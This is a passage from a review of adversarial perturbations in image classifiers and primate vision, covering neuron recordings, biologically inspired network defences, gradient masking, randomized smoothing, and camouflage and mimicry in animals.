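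They also used the model to test whether one fixed perturbation, added to every photograph, could push the sites' responses in a chosen direction. The model predicted no net effect, so they computed a separate perturbation for each image. If the prediction is right, this kind of attack would be much harder in nature, where one pattern has to work in many scenes. However, they did not test the prediction on the monkeys, and it applies to changes spread over a whole picture, not to a marking that moves with an animal's body.

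Perturbations still shifted the neurons' responses when the scene kept changing, as long as each view had its own perturbation. Gaziv and colleagues cut photographs of natural scenes into sequences of eight views and showed each view for about 180 milliseconds, roughly as long as the eye rests on one spot. Responses shifted by an average of 2.9 standard deviations, compared with 3.2 in the usual laboratory procedure. Eye movements alone may therefore not protect these neurons from an opponent that could alter every view in time, although no living opponent could do this.

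### Brain scans of people

Researchers can rarely put electrodes in people's visual cortex, so most human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood flow as a sign of activity. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2021) scanned three people, one of whom was an author, for *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks*. The participants saw 40 ordinary photographs, 40 versions with added noise that made AlexNet mislabel them, and 40 patterns that looked like meaningless noise to people but that AlexNet gave the same labels as the original photographs, with over 99% confidence.

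For each brain area, the researchers tabulated how much the activity differed between every pair of the 40 photographs. They made the same table for the perturbed photographs and for the noise patterns, then correlated the tables. A high correlation means the area distinguishes the pictures in both sets in much the same way. In all five areas examined, from V1 to an object-selective area called the lateral occipital cortex, the perturbed photographs matched the originals better than the noise patterns did, which is consistent with what people saw.

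AlexNet's final output mistakenly grouped the noise patterns with the photographs. In every earlier layer, however, the noise patterns were no closer to the photographs than the perturbed pictures were.

The study shows that AlexNet's adversarial images don't fool the human visual cortex the way they fool the network. This is only weak evidence that the cortex is robust, because nobody searched for perturbations that would affect the people. Zhang and colleagues also had fainter perturbations but did not test them in the scanner, because they thought showing two pictures that look the same would amount to showing one picture twice. The recordings from monkeys give reason to doubt this, since neurons responded differently to pictures that people could hardly tell apart. fMRI might have missed such an effect anyway, because each measurement combines the activity of a great many neurons.

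### Sensitive neurons and stable perception

Perturbations of length 4 can make a site in IT respond to a picture of a dog as strongly as to its preferred kind of object, yet people normally still see a dog in pictures changed this little. Guo and colleagues suggest that perception may be less stable than it seems, or that some later process may correct the errors, either across the population of neurons in IT or in an area that receives its output.

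There is some evidence that human perception is unstable. Gaziv and colleagues showed in 2023 that perturbations within a budget of 30 change most of people's reports, and Veerabadran and colleagues found that perturbations of length 3.5 or less bias people's choices by a few percentage points. However, a budget of 30 is more than seven times the length that reverses a site's preference, and the bias at the smaller lengths is slight. People may be less stable than researchers had assumed, but the instability found so far is much smaller than that of single sites.

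This comparison uses different species and different perturbations. The direct test would be to show a monkey perturbations optimised against its own neurons during a recognition task. If its neurons changed their preferences but its choices stayed the same, the discrepancy between neurons and behaviour would be real. If its choices changed too, the apparent stability of human perception would come from testing people with perturbations made for another brain.

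At least some changes to activity in these areas affect what an animal sees. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) found that applying electric current to high-level visual cortex in two macaques during a recognition task, with the stimulation chosen using a model, significantly changed what the animals reported seeing. However, electric current spreads to many neighbouring neurons, while a perturbation aimed at one site may not affect most of its neighbours.

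That difference suggests a simpler explanation: a single site is the wrong unit to compare with a whole animal's perception. Suppose a later stage averages the responses of N sites, all of which help to distinguish dogs from other animals. A perturbation of length ε can shift each site by at most εg, where g is the site's sensitivity per unit of length. If all the sites are most sensitive to the same change in the image, one perturbation shifts them all, and the average moves by εg. If their most sensitive directions are at right angles to one another, the average can move by at most

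εg/√N

Averaging across sites preserves the difference between dogs and other animals whether the sites' weaknesses are shared or unrelated. So a population of N sites with unrelated weaknesses is √N times as robust as one whose sites share a weakness, even though the individual sites are equally sensitive.

The 2025 recordings suggest that sites in IT have at least partly separate weaknesses, because the researchers could change one site's response while hardly affecting the others. They estimate that IT probably has 1,000 or more independent dimensions. With N = 1,000, √N is about 32, so a length of 4.0 for a single site would become about 126 for the average, which is nearly the typical distance between two unrelated photographs. The budget of 30 that changed people's reports is 7.5 times the single-site length, which would correspond to about 56 independent sites.

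These numbers come from different species and tasks, neurons don't respond linearly to such large changes, and later areas probably weight their inputs rather than just averaging them. The calculation shows only that pooling could plausibly account for a gap of this size without any special defence. Pooling would be useful even without an adversary, because averaging reduces the effect of random variation in single neurons, so any robustness it provides would be a by-product of coping with that variation.

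Pooling is a limited defence because an attacker who knew the weights could target the pooled signal directly. Some of the chosen directions in the 2025 recordings combined up to five sites, and the perturbations moved activity along those too. Nobody knows how far such an attack could shift activity across the whole of IT, which contains about 10 million neurons.

The brain might also correct for perturbations more actively. In the recordings by Guo and colleagues and by Gaziv and colleagues, perturbations pushed neurons into states that natural images rarely produce. A later stage might ignore such states or pull them back towards familiar ones. Gaziv and colleagues suggest something similar, that many different patterns of activity in IT may correspond to the same percept. Correction could also come from feedback that arrives after the first wave of activity. If so, images that fool networks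 should mislead IT briefly before the response recovers. Yuan and colleagues found no consistent sign of this in the time course of their recordings, but their images were built to fool standard networks and may never have misled the neurons.

The comparison with artificial networks is uncertain for the same reason. Units in a robustly trained network may share more or fewer of their weaknesses than sites in IT do, so equal sensitivity in single units doesn't imply equal robustness in the whole system. A fairer test would be to record from many sites, train a classifier on their combined responses, and optimise perturbations against that classifier, then repeat the procedure with an equal number of network units and an equally imperfect guide model. Yuan and colleagues came closest to this, because they targeted the response pattern of 22 neurons and judged the result with classifiers that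 read the whole recorded group. Their low success rate could mean that the population is robust, but their guide model was a standard network fitted only once, a kind that later proved poor at controlling neurons.

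## Features of eyes and brains tested in artificial networks

Recordings from IT show how much a perturbation can change neurons' responses, but not which parts of the visual system keep perception stable. Researchers cannot remove the fovea or neural noise from a monkey and then retest it, but they can easily do this kind of experiment with artificial networks. They build two versions of a network that differ in one feature borrowed from biology, train both on the same images, attack each with full knowledge of its workings, and compare how many images each still classifies correctly.

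These comparisons depend heavily on the size limit of the attack. Suppose a feature only doubles the typical distance to the nearest decision boundary, from 0.2 to 0.4, so that an attacker needs a perturbation twice as long. Under attacks of length 0.3, the network without the feature gets almost everything wrong and the network with it gets almost everything right. Under attacks of length 3, a common limit in adversarial training, both fail completely.

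### Blur and uneven sampling

The eye's optics blur the image slightly before it reaches the retina, which weakens fine detail much more than coarse patterns. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of s pixels multiplies the strength of a pattern with f cycles per pixel by

exp(−2π²s²f²)

A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel leaves stripes one pixel wide with 0.7% of their strength, but a pattern that repeats every 16 pixels keeps 93%. Blur would remove almost all of a finely detailed perturbation, but an attacker who knows about the blur can use coarser patterns, which lose little strength. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* reports that blur alone made a network only slightly more robust.

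Tomaso Poggio's group at MIT, which ran those tests, had more success with the uneven spacing of the eye's photoreceptors. They resampled each picture around each of five fixation points, densely at the point and more sparsely further away, and averaged the network's scores for the five views. Each view keeps fine detail in a different place, so it captures a different part of a perturbation, and the perturbation has to shift the average across all five.

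In networks trained on ten categories, this feature raised accuracy under attack by up to 30 percentage points over the better of two comparison networks, for changes of up to 0.02 per pixel value (about five grey levels). It gave no gain against some attacks. At a limit of 0.05, accuracy fell to 1.4% in one test, even though an attack counted as successful only if the right category dropped out of the network's top three. The feature did not reduce accuracy on untouched pictures. On the full ImageNet collection, the network labelled 62.9% of these correctly, compared with 61.3% for the better comparison network.

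That comparison network also averaged its scores over five regions of the picture, so using five regions can't explain the gain. The loss of detail can't explain it either, because shrinking the whole picture evenly and enlarging it again made the network less robust. Poggio's group attribute the gain to the unevenness itself, and speculate that it causes the network to learn larger features.

They also tested a feature of V1, where neurons that respond to the same place cover areas of different sizes. The network received four crops of increasing size around each fixation point, all shrunk to 40 by 40 pixels. Robustness improved about as much as with uneven sampling, but ordinary accuracy on ImageNet fell to 56.3%. A network with both features was no more robust than one with either feature alone.

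In one of the group's checks, which changed each pixel value by up to 0.005, the unevenly sampling network was correct on 93% of pictures when the perturbations were designed on a standard network, but on only 56% when they were designed on the unevenly sampling network itself. Experiments with people have used only transferred perturbations, meaning ones designed on another system, so a person with no more protection than this network could look almost immune.

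### Defences that hide the gradient

A feature can also make a network look more robust than it is through gradient masking, which hides the gradients that many attacks use. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) described three causes: a step such as rounding has no useful gradient, a random step gives a different gradient each time, and a long chain of repeated steps can shrink the gradient to almost nothing or make it explode.

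An attacker can get around most of these obstacles, for example by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, or by averaging the gradient over many random draws. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a major machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They defeated six of these completely and one partly.

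Three standard checks for masking are that an attack with no effective size limit always succeeds, an attack with many steps beats one with a single step, and an attack that uses the gradient beats one that doesn't. The unevenly sampling network passed all three, although the comparison with the Boundary Attack, which doesn't use the gradient, used only one picture, of a panda. Passing these checks rules out the common symptoms of masking, but a stronger attack may still exist.

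A study of electrical coupling in the retina shows how much masking can matter. Neighbouring photoreceptors are joined by gap junctions, channels that let current flow directly from one cell to the next. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, modelled a grid of such cells, one for each pixel. The voltage Vᵢ of cell i follows

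C dVᵢ/dt = −g_L(Vᵢ − E_L) + g Σⱼ(Vⱼ − Vᵢ) + Iᵢ

Here C is the cell's capacitance, g_L the conductance through which charge leaks away, E_L the resting voltage, g the conductance of each gap junction and Iᵢ the current that the light produces. The sum runs over the neighbouring cells, so each cell's voltage moves towards theirs. With the study's values of 1.4 nanosiemens for the leak and 5 for the coupling, the response to a checkerboard of single pixels would settle at 1.4/(1.4 + 8 × 5), or 3.4%, of the response to an equally large uniform change, so coupling acts much like blur. The model then passes each cell's peak voltage over 300 milliseconds to an ordinary network.

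Yue and colleagues tested three networks on greyscale versions of the small CIFAR-10 photographs, with changes of up to 0.03 per pixel value. The networks labelled 44% to 68% of the attacked pictures correctly with the filter, but only about 10% with JPEG compression or coarser pixel values. Training with random black and white dots raised the ResNet50's accuracy on attacked pictures to 83%.

However, the researchers had computed these perturbations on the network without the filter. When they rewrote the filter as a network of 600 repeated steps and let the gradient pass through it, the attacks succeeded. The resulting perturbations resembled those that fool an unprotected network. Yue and colleagues conclude that the gap junctions probably mask the true gradient.

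They suggest that the visual system may still benefit, because the cortex sends no feedback to the retina through which a gradient could pass. But the attacker calculates the gradient, so the victim's nerves don't have to carry it. A species evolving to fool a viewer wouldn't need a gradient either, since evolutionary search can succeed where gradients are masked.

### A model of V1 with noisy neurons

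Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, replaced the first layer of standard networks with a fixed model of V1. They did this because they had observed that networks with a layer that better matched recordings from monkey V1 also tended to be more robust to attack.

The model has 512 filters, each responding to a small patch of stripes with a particular orientation and width. According to *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024), half of them imitate simple cells and half complex cells, two types of V1 neuron. A simple cell responds only when the stripes are in the right position, while a complex cell responds wherever they fall within its patch. The filters' properties follow distributions measured by physiologists and do not change during training.

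The model then adds noise to every response. In an awake monkey, the variance of a neuron's spike count roughly equals its mean, so a neuron that averages four spikes has a standard deviation of about two. This noise hides a perturbation that shifts the neuron's count by a tenth of a spike, but an attacker can still succeed by shifting many neurons together.

Nautilus reports that the V1 model made networks about four times as accurate on adversarial images, with hardly any loss of accuracy on ordinary ones. The model outperformed adversarial training only on types of attack that the training had not included. All its components contributed, and the noise mattered most. In 2021, the same laboratory and its collaborators added noise to a network modelled on hearing, and again found that the noise contributed greatly to resisting attacks.

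In *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, Su and Kempe (2023) point out that the original tests used attacks only one-sixteenth as large as is standard. They repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with the standard limit of 8/255. They also replaced the V1 filters with a wavelet transform, which splits a picture into patterns of different sizes and orientations and uses no measurements from monkeys.

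| First stage of the network | Correct, untouched pictures | Correct under attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| V1 model with neuron-like noise | 58.7% | 9.5% |
| V1 model without noise | 64.4% | 0.9% |
| Wavelets with constant noise, standard deviation 0.2 | 46.1% | 24.8% |
| Wavelets with constant noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 56.3% | 20.7% |
| Wavelets without noise | 76.4% | 0.04% |
| Ordinary first layer, adversarial training | 58.1% | 31.5% |

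A score of 9.5% is no better than guessing among ten categories, but a standard network scores zero because the attack steers it to wrong answers. The V1 model therefore provides some protection, though far less than the first tests suggested.

Even these figures may be too high for the noisy networks. Su and Kempe also used AutoAttack, a normally stronger set of attacks, and it left the V1 model correct on 27.6% of pictures instead of 9.5%. A stronger search should never do worse, so the noise was probably hindering the attacks. The best wavelet network showed the same anomaly, but the adversarially trained network did not.

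Su and Kempe interpret their result as evidence that robustness doesn't require close imitation of the cortex. But the V1 filters and the wavelets are similar in that both divide the image by size and orientation, so the result is evidence against the need for fine biological detail more than against the general design of V1. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) concludes that the detail is needed. However, it measured robustness to 15 kinds of ordinary image corruption, so both findings may be right.

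### How noise can guarantee robustness

Joel Dapello told Nautilus that his team had not worked out why noise interacts with the other features. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives a proof for a simpler kind of noise. The proof applies to a classifier that labels many copies of a picture, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and takes a majority vote.

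Suppose the right label comes up with probability p. If an attacker shifts the picture by a length r, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. The attacker gains most if a flat boundary separates right from wrong answers and the shift points straight at it. Even then, the probability of the right label is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This stays above one half, so the vote can't change, as long as

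r < σ Φ⁻¹(p)

The right-hand side is the expression Ford and colleagues used to estimate the distance to the nearest error. Here it is a guarantee because it applies to the vote, not to the classifier's answer on a single picture.

If σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, no perturbation shorter than 0.32 can change the vote, since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. A perturbation of length 0.2 could lower the probability of the right label from 90% to 68% at worst. To extend the guarantee to the barely noticeable length of 1, the classifier would have to be right on 99.997% of the noisy copies. With twice as much noise, 97.7% would be enough, but the pictures would be harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed a correct answer for 49% of pictures against perturbations up to 0.5 in length.

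No cleverer attack can overturn this result, so it lacks the weakness of defences that hide their gradients. It also means that noise can protect against very small perturbations even if no opponent has ever existed. An animal that gets only one noisy glance cannot take a vote over several, but its chance of being right still falls gradually as the perturbation grows.

The proof applies to a brain only if the noise is present when each decision is made. If a later stage averaged all the noisy responses before making a single decision, the noise would cancel and the guarantee would no longer hold. The noise in V1 also comes after the first filters, so a guarantee there would cover changes in V1's responses. If the earlier stages can stretch a change in the image by a factor of L, the guarantee covers image changes only 1/L as large. The formula also assumes constant noise, while a neuron's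 noise grows with its response. Photon noise in dim light fits the assumptions better because it enters with the image, but its strength still varies with brightness.

### Learning from monkey neurons, and feedback

Researchers can train a network to respond as real neurons do, instead of modelling V1 by hand. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) describes a network trained simultaneously to classify ImageNet photographs and to predict recordings from macaque V1. The network tended to rely more on the important parts of a picture and less on irrelevant noise.

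Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) did something similar with recordings from IT. The networks became more robust to attack and behaved more like people, according to Qian, Geisler and Wei (2026) in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*. This kind of training changes which features of a picture the network uses, rather than filtering the perturbation, and presumably favours features that a small change can't easily alter. It can't provide complete protection, though, since optimised perturbations strongly affect single sites in IT itself.

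In *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback* (2020), Huang, Gornet and colleagues built a network with feedback. It generates the features implied by its first prediction, combines them with the features it received, and repeats the process until the two agree. They reported better accuracy under attack than for similar networks without feedback.

Suppose a network with feedback gives a weight of 0.6 to the features predicted from its first guess and 0.4 to the features it receives. If the guess and the prediction are both accurate, only 40% of the perturbation remains after one round. But if the perturbation has already changed the guess, the feedback supplies features of the wrong object and strengthens the mistake. Feedback therefore helps most against perturbations that are almost strong enough to succeed. The repeated rounds also make gradients harder to compute reliably,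 so any gain in robustness needs to be checked for gradient masking.

### Training on an infant's view of the world

Newborn babies see blurred images with little contrast or colour, and their vision improves over years. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested whether this gradual improvement makes vision more robust. They used measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 to build a training schedule for artificial networks. In the version used for most tests, each pass through the training images represented two months of life.

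The schedule changed three properties of the images:

- Blur started at newborn level and decreased with age.
- Colour faded in gradually from grey.
- To imitate weak sensitivity to contrast, the program split each picture into patterns of different spatial frequency and deleted those below a threshold, which fell with age.

All testing used sharp, full-colour pictures, so nothing removed the perturbations at that stage. Any gain came from the features the network had learned to detect.

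Under an attack of many gradient steps, accuracy rose from 11% with ordinary training to 39% with the infant schedule. Under a single-step attack, it rose from 17% to 40%. But these attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level. An ordinary image file could not store such a change, because it rounds to whole grey levels. For a 224 by 224 colour picture, the whole perturbation would have a length of at most 0.39. The limit of 4/255 often used to test adversarial training is about 16 times as large as the 0.001 limit used here. The difference between the two networks is real, but both are fragile, and we can infer little from it about the perturbations that people resist.

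Lu and colleagues also report gains against what they call black-box attacks, but these were random noise, including scattered black and white pixels. Adversarially trained networks did well against the gradient attacks but did worse than the infant-trained network on the random noise.

Contrast mattered more than blur. Lu and colleagues showed networks pictures with the shape of one object and the surface texture of another. When its answer matched either the shape or the texture, the ordinary network chose the shape 34% of the time. Training with infant blur alone raised this to 41%, and with infant contrast alone to 73%. Adults choose the shape about 96% of the time. Contrast was also the main source of robustness to attack. Lu and colleagues explain that weak patterns mostly carry texture, even when they are coarse, while strong ones carry the overall shape.

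When the researchers showed the network the same kinds of degraded picture in random order instead of by age, it relied less on shape. This suggests that order, not just variety, affects the preference for shape. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) added another property of infant experience, smooth change between successive views, and reported better robustness to ordinary image corruptions.

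Lu and colleagues connect their results to children born with cataracts, who can have lasting trouble recognising how parts are arranged even after surgery. They suggest that these children missed part of the normal slow development of vision. That is plausible, but a cataract can deprive a child of nearly all patterned vision, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of starting with a blurred view.

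If people do gain robustness this way, they learn much of it. The timetable on which eyes and brain mature may be inherited, but an obvious explanation for it is that these organs need time to grow. Sleep may also be a source of learned robustness. Nautilus describes a 2020 experiment in which Maksim Bazhenov's laboratory gave a trained network a "sleep" phase, during which its connections changed without any labelled images. Afterwards it took more noise to fool the network, though its accuracy on ordinary images dropped slightly.

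### A defence inspired by eye movements

Even when a person stares at one spot, the eyes make tiny movements, so the retina receives a series of slightly different views. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) drew on this in *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*. Their network receives the same picture at several resolutions at once, each with small random shifts and noise. It also combines the predictions of several of its layers, using a rule that limits the influence of any one layer. A perturbation would have to work at every resolution and on most of the layers to change the answer.

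Without adversarial training, the network kept 48% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 categories, when tested with AutoAttack, the same set of attacks that Su and Kempe used, at changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. Successful perturbations often looked to people like the category they were aimed at, as if the network had failed only when the picture really had changed.

Later that year, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* found that the defence's randomness and its rule for combining layers severely masked the gradient. Attacks of the same size that used standard methods to get around this masking reduced the accuracy from 48% to 14%.

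The remaining 14% may reflect some real robustness, or a search that could still improve. The case also shows that perturbations that look meaningful to people are not reliable evidence of a robust network. It removes most of the evidence that this version of the eye-movement idea is enough to protect a network, though eye movements may still be useful to animals.

### From a network to an animal

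A successful test can show at most that a feature is sufficient for some robustness in a particular network against particular attacks. Among features of the eye, the evidence for this is strongest for uneven sampling, which passed the usual checks for masking. The proof for noise averaging is stronger still. These tests don't establish that the same feature protects an animal, because different features can produce similar robustness. Wavelets with constant noise, for example, improved a network's robustness more than a careful model of V1 did.

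Qian and colleagues provide more direct evidence that networks can become more robust without becoming more like the brain. They took recordings from V4 and IT in two macaques that viewed 3,200 pictures in eight categories. For each pair of categories, they found the combination of neural responses that best separated the two, then used it to score how strongly each picture leaned towards one category or the other. They scored the pictures in the same way using artificial networks and correlated the scores. The two monkeys correlated at 0.57. Adversarial training made the networks more like one another but no more like the monkeys. Standard networks correlated with the monkeys at 0.29 on average and robustly trained ones at 0.27, although the robustly trained networks correlated with one another at 0.69.

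So a robust network is not necessarily robust in the same way as a monkey. To show that a feature matters in animals, researchers would have to vary it in animals, for instance by testing whether perturbations affect people more when their eye movements are suppressed. They would also need perturbations designed to account for the feature, since those transferred from a standard network hardly affected even networks with uneven sampling, which is a modest defence.

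A feature's usefulness against attacks is even weaker evidence of why it evolved. Yue and colleagues call robustness and adversarial defence a key function of the retina, but they also say that gap junctions reduce noise in varying light. Selection for noise reduction could have spread this coupling among animals that never faced a deceptive opponent. The artificial networks have no ancestors whose survival depended on resisting deception, though adversarial training is a loose parallel. To find out whether selection by opponents shaped a feature, biologists would have to compare populations that faced deceptive opponents with similar populations that did not.

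## Camouflage and mimicry

Many animals do face deceptive opponents. Prey escape when a predator overlooks or misidentifies them, and some birds leave their eggs to be raised by other birds that fail to spot the difference. Biologists call the animal whose perception a pattern acts on the receiver, and distinguish several ways of misleading it:

| Kind of pattern | Effect on the receiver | Example |
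|---|---|---|
| Background matching | The animal's colour, brightness and pattern resemble its surroundings, so the receiver doesn't detect it | White underwing moth on birch bark |
| Disruptive colouration | Markings create false edges, so the receiver doesn't make out the true outline | Wood tiger moth |
| Masquerade | The receiver detects the animal but takes it for something inedible or unimportant | Peppered moth caterpillar, which looks like a twig |
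| Motion dazzle | Bold stripes or zigzags make the receiver misjudge speed and direction | Zebra (a disputed case) |
| Batesian mimicry | A harmless animal resembles a dangerous one that the receiver avoids | Hornet hoverfly |
| Egg mimicry | A brood parasite's egg resembles the host's, so the host raises the parasite's chick | Cuckoo finch in the nest of a tawny-flanked prinia, a small African warbler |

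The first two descriptions follow the definitions collected in *Outstanding issues in the study of antipredator defenses*. Masquerade can be hard to confirm. According to *Finding a signal hidden among noise*, European cuttlefish seem able to make themselves look like rocks, but it is difficult to show that a predator mistakes them for rocks rather than failing to notice them.

### What an ideal observer would miss

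All these patterns can cause mistakes, as adversarial perturbations do, but the mistakes may have different causes. One way to separate them is to consider how well an ideal observer, a theoretical viewer that makes the best possible use of the information in an image, would perform. When an ideal observer fails, the image lacks the information needed to avoid the mistake.

Suppose half of a set of pictures show bark with a moth on it, and half show bare bark. Let p(x) be the probability that a picture with a moth looks exactly like x, and q(x) the same for a picture without one. The ideal observer answers "moth" whenever p(x) is larger than q(x). Its accuracy is

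½ + ¼ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

where the sum runs over all possible pictures. If moths match the bark so well that p and q are identical, the sum is zero and even the ideal observer is reduced to guessing. If 40% of the moths show a sliver of outline that never occurs on bare bark, and the rest match perfectly, the ideal observer is right 70% of the time. Good camouflage works by making p and q more alike, which removes or hides the evidence.

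An adversarial perturbation too small for people to notice removes practically none of the information that distinguishes the object in a photograph from other things. An ideal observer would still recognise a goldfinch in the altered photograph, so a network that gives another answer fails because of how it uses that information.

If even an ideal observer would fail, no change in how a predator's brain processes the image will help. Selection could still favour predators that get more information by having sharper eyes, looking for longer or moving to a better viewpoint. A defence in the processing can spread only where an ideal observer would succeed and the real animal doesn't.

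An ideal observer also considers how common things are. Suppose one twig-like object in 1,000 is a caterpillar, and a bird notices a detail that is 20 times as likely on a caterpillar as on a twig. The chance that the object is a caterpillar is still only about 2%, so the bird may do better to search elsewhere. A masquerading caterpillar therefore doesn't have to be a perfect copy, and a bird that ignores it may still have processed the image well.

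### Disruptive edges

Disruptive markings may both remove part of an animal's visible outline and exploit how predators process what remains. Where a patch that matches the background reaches the edge of the body, part of the outline disappears, even for an ideal observer. Bold markings inside the body leave the remaining outline unchanged. If they draw a predator's attention to false edges, they exploit the way the predator groups edges into objects.

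A calculation can separate the effect of missing evidence from the effect of false edges. Suppose a moth's outline has 100 short segments, and each gives independent evidence of a moth, with a signal 0.3 times the standard deviation of the noise. An ideal observer combines them into a signal of 0.3 × √100 = 3, and is right 93% of the time when half the pictures contain a moth. If markings erase 60 of the segments, the signal falls to 0.3 × √40, or about 1.9, and accuracy falls to 83%. A real predator whose accuracy fell much further would be reacting to the false edges as well as to the missing evidence.

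Experiments on disruptive markings usually measure only the real predator's performance. In *Warning coloration can be disruptive*, great tits searched an aviary for paper moths with the wing patterns of the wood tiger moth. The bright patches reached the edge of the wing on some moths and stopped short of it on others. The researchers first checked whether the birds preferred one pattern or brightness, which would have biased the result. This design can show whether patches at the edge protect a moth, but not whether they would hinder an ideal observer equally.

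*The Making and Breaking of Camouflage* (Lamdouar, 2023) scores camouflage by how closely an animal's features match the background and how visible its boundary is. It notes that even a partly visible contour can reveal the animal. Scores like these measure how much visual evidence of the animal remains in an image, so researchers could use them to estimate how much of a predator's failure to detect prey is due to missing evidence.

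### Stripes in motion

Motion dazzle would be a closer parallel to an adversarial perturbation, because a boldly striped animal is often easy to see. Stevens, Searle and colleagues (2011), in *Motion dazzle and camouflage as distinct anti-predator defenses*, point out that such patterns often look conspicuous, so a pattern that protects a moving animal might leave it less camouflaged at rest. *Motion dazzle and the effects of target patterning on capture success* describes how the Allies applied the idea to some ships in both world wars, painting them with striking geometric patterns and hoping to make their course and speed hard to judge.

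Stripes could mislead a motion detector that responds to only a small part of the scene. Such a detector cannot register movement along a stripe, because the stripe looks the same all the way along. If the animal moves at speed v, and its direction is at an angle θ to the perpendicular of its stripes, the detector registers a speed of only

v cos θ

At an angle of 60°, the stripes appear to move at half the animal's true speed, and in the wrong direction. The animal's outline still shows where it is at each moment, so an ideal observer could work out the true speed. A predator that relied on the stripes and ignored the outline would therefore have a weakness in how it judges motion.

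It is uncertain whether dazzle patterns protect wild animals. Stevens and colleagues had people catch moving and stationary targets in a computer game, and described their study as the first empirical exploration of how dazzle relates to camouflage. Human players may not respond to these patterns as lions do, and zebra stripes may have other functions.

Fast movement can also produce ordinary camouflage. *Stealth and deception*, a study of hunting cuttlefish, describes flicker-fusion camouflage, in which an animal moves so fast that its markings blur together and stand out less from the background. A camera with a short exposure would record the markings clearly, but the viewer's eye doesn't. To judge how well a predator's brain handles this blur, we have to compare it with an ideal observer that receives the same signals from the eye.

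A similar problem arises with flat wings that appear to have depth. *Reconstructing illusory camouflage patterns on moth wings using computer vision* applies algorithms to the wing patterns of six species, including the green fruit-piercing moth. To people, these patterns seem to contain varying amounts of shading and other depth cues. If a wing looks exactly like a photograph of a curled leaf, even an ideal observer with one still view would be fooled. An observer that could compare the views from two eyes, or move its head, could tell that the wing was flat.

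### Imperfect mimics

Many hoverflies look only loosely like wasps. People can tell them apart, and birds seem to have enough visual information to do so too. If birds avoid these flies anyway, the flies may have evolved to match only the features that birds weigh most. This would resemble an adversarial attack on a neural network's weaknesses.

Kazemi and colleagues tested this idea in a 2014 experiment described in *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions*. Blue tits learned which artificial prey came with a reward, using differences in colour, pattern and shape. Colour strongly influenced the birds' choices, while pattern and shape had less effect. A mimic with the right colour could therefore gain protection even if its shape was wrong.

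But relying on colour may be sensible. The same review suggests that pattern and shape could rank lower because they are less reliable across distances and viewing angles. An ideal observer would also give unreliable cues little weight. It would use all the cues in a test with clearly visible prey, but a bird's habits come from a lifetime of seeing prey less clearly.

The cost of a mistake matters as well. Let p be the probability that an insect is a harmless fly, b the value of eating it and c the cost of attacking a wasp. Attacking pays only if

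p × b > (1 − p) × c

If a sting harms a bird ten times as much as a meal benefits it, the bird should attack only when it is more than 91% sure the prey is harmless. A bird that leaves a hoverfly alone may therefore have seen how it differs from a stinging insect and still decided against the risk. In the blue tit experiment, however, the wrong prey brought no reward and presumably no sting, so fear of a harmful mistake is a less likely explanation for the birds' reliance on colour.

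*Combined measures of mimetic fidelity explain imperfect mimicry* describes how to distinguish between explanations for imperfect mimicry by measuring both how much mimics differ in appearance from their model and how receivers respond to each. If mimics stay imperfect because there is little selection for a better likeness, they should look different from the model but get much the same response. If they stay imperfect because the model keeps evolving away from them, receivers should also respond differently to the two. A similar response doesn't prove that receivers can't see the difference, since they may respond that way out of caution.

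*Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli* examines how predators weight features, using printed insects ranging from an ordinary fly to the common wasp. Shape, colour, pattern and size could each be fly-like, intermediate or wasp-like, and the researchers made 31 of the 81 possible combinations. They note that birds usually give colour precedence, but that predators may switch to other features once a mimic's colour is close to the wasp's. If so, a mimic can exploit a heavily weighted feature only until predators find a better one. A bird that learns to switch removes this weakness without any evolutionary change.

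Imperfect mimicry is therefore probably the nearest natural parallel among these cases, though the changes are large and plainly visible.

### Digital moths and living jays

In most field examples, biologists see only the patterns evolution has already produced. In *Visual Predators Select for Crypticity and Polymorphism in Virtual Prey*, Bond and Kamil (2002) watched patterns evolve by having four captive blue jays hunt digital moths on a screen. The moths were triangles about 6 mm high, in shades of grey, on a grainy background. Each moth's 117-byte genome specified 18 overlapping wing patches and the overall brightness and contrast.

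A population contained 200 moths, and each moth appeared once a day to one of the jays. Half the displays contained no moth. A jay that pecked a moth received food, and one that found nothing could peck a green circle to move on. Moths that the jays overlooked were 2.5 times as likely to become parents as the average detected moth. Among detected moths, those that took longer to find were slightly more likely to become parents. Each offspring had a 936-bit genome that combined those of its two parents, with about three random mutations. The offspring replaced the whole population the next day.

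Bond and Kamil ran this experiment three times from the same starting population, for 100 generations each time. An index of how closely the moths' range of greys matched the background rose from 0.47 to 0.60. It also rose slightly in control populations that bred at random, because the starting moths happened to be unusually conspicuous. All three hunted populations still ended significantly higher than the controls. The jays found 92% of the least camouflaged moths and 76% of the most camouflaged ones.

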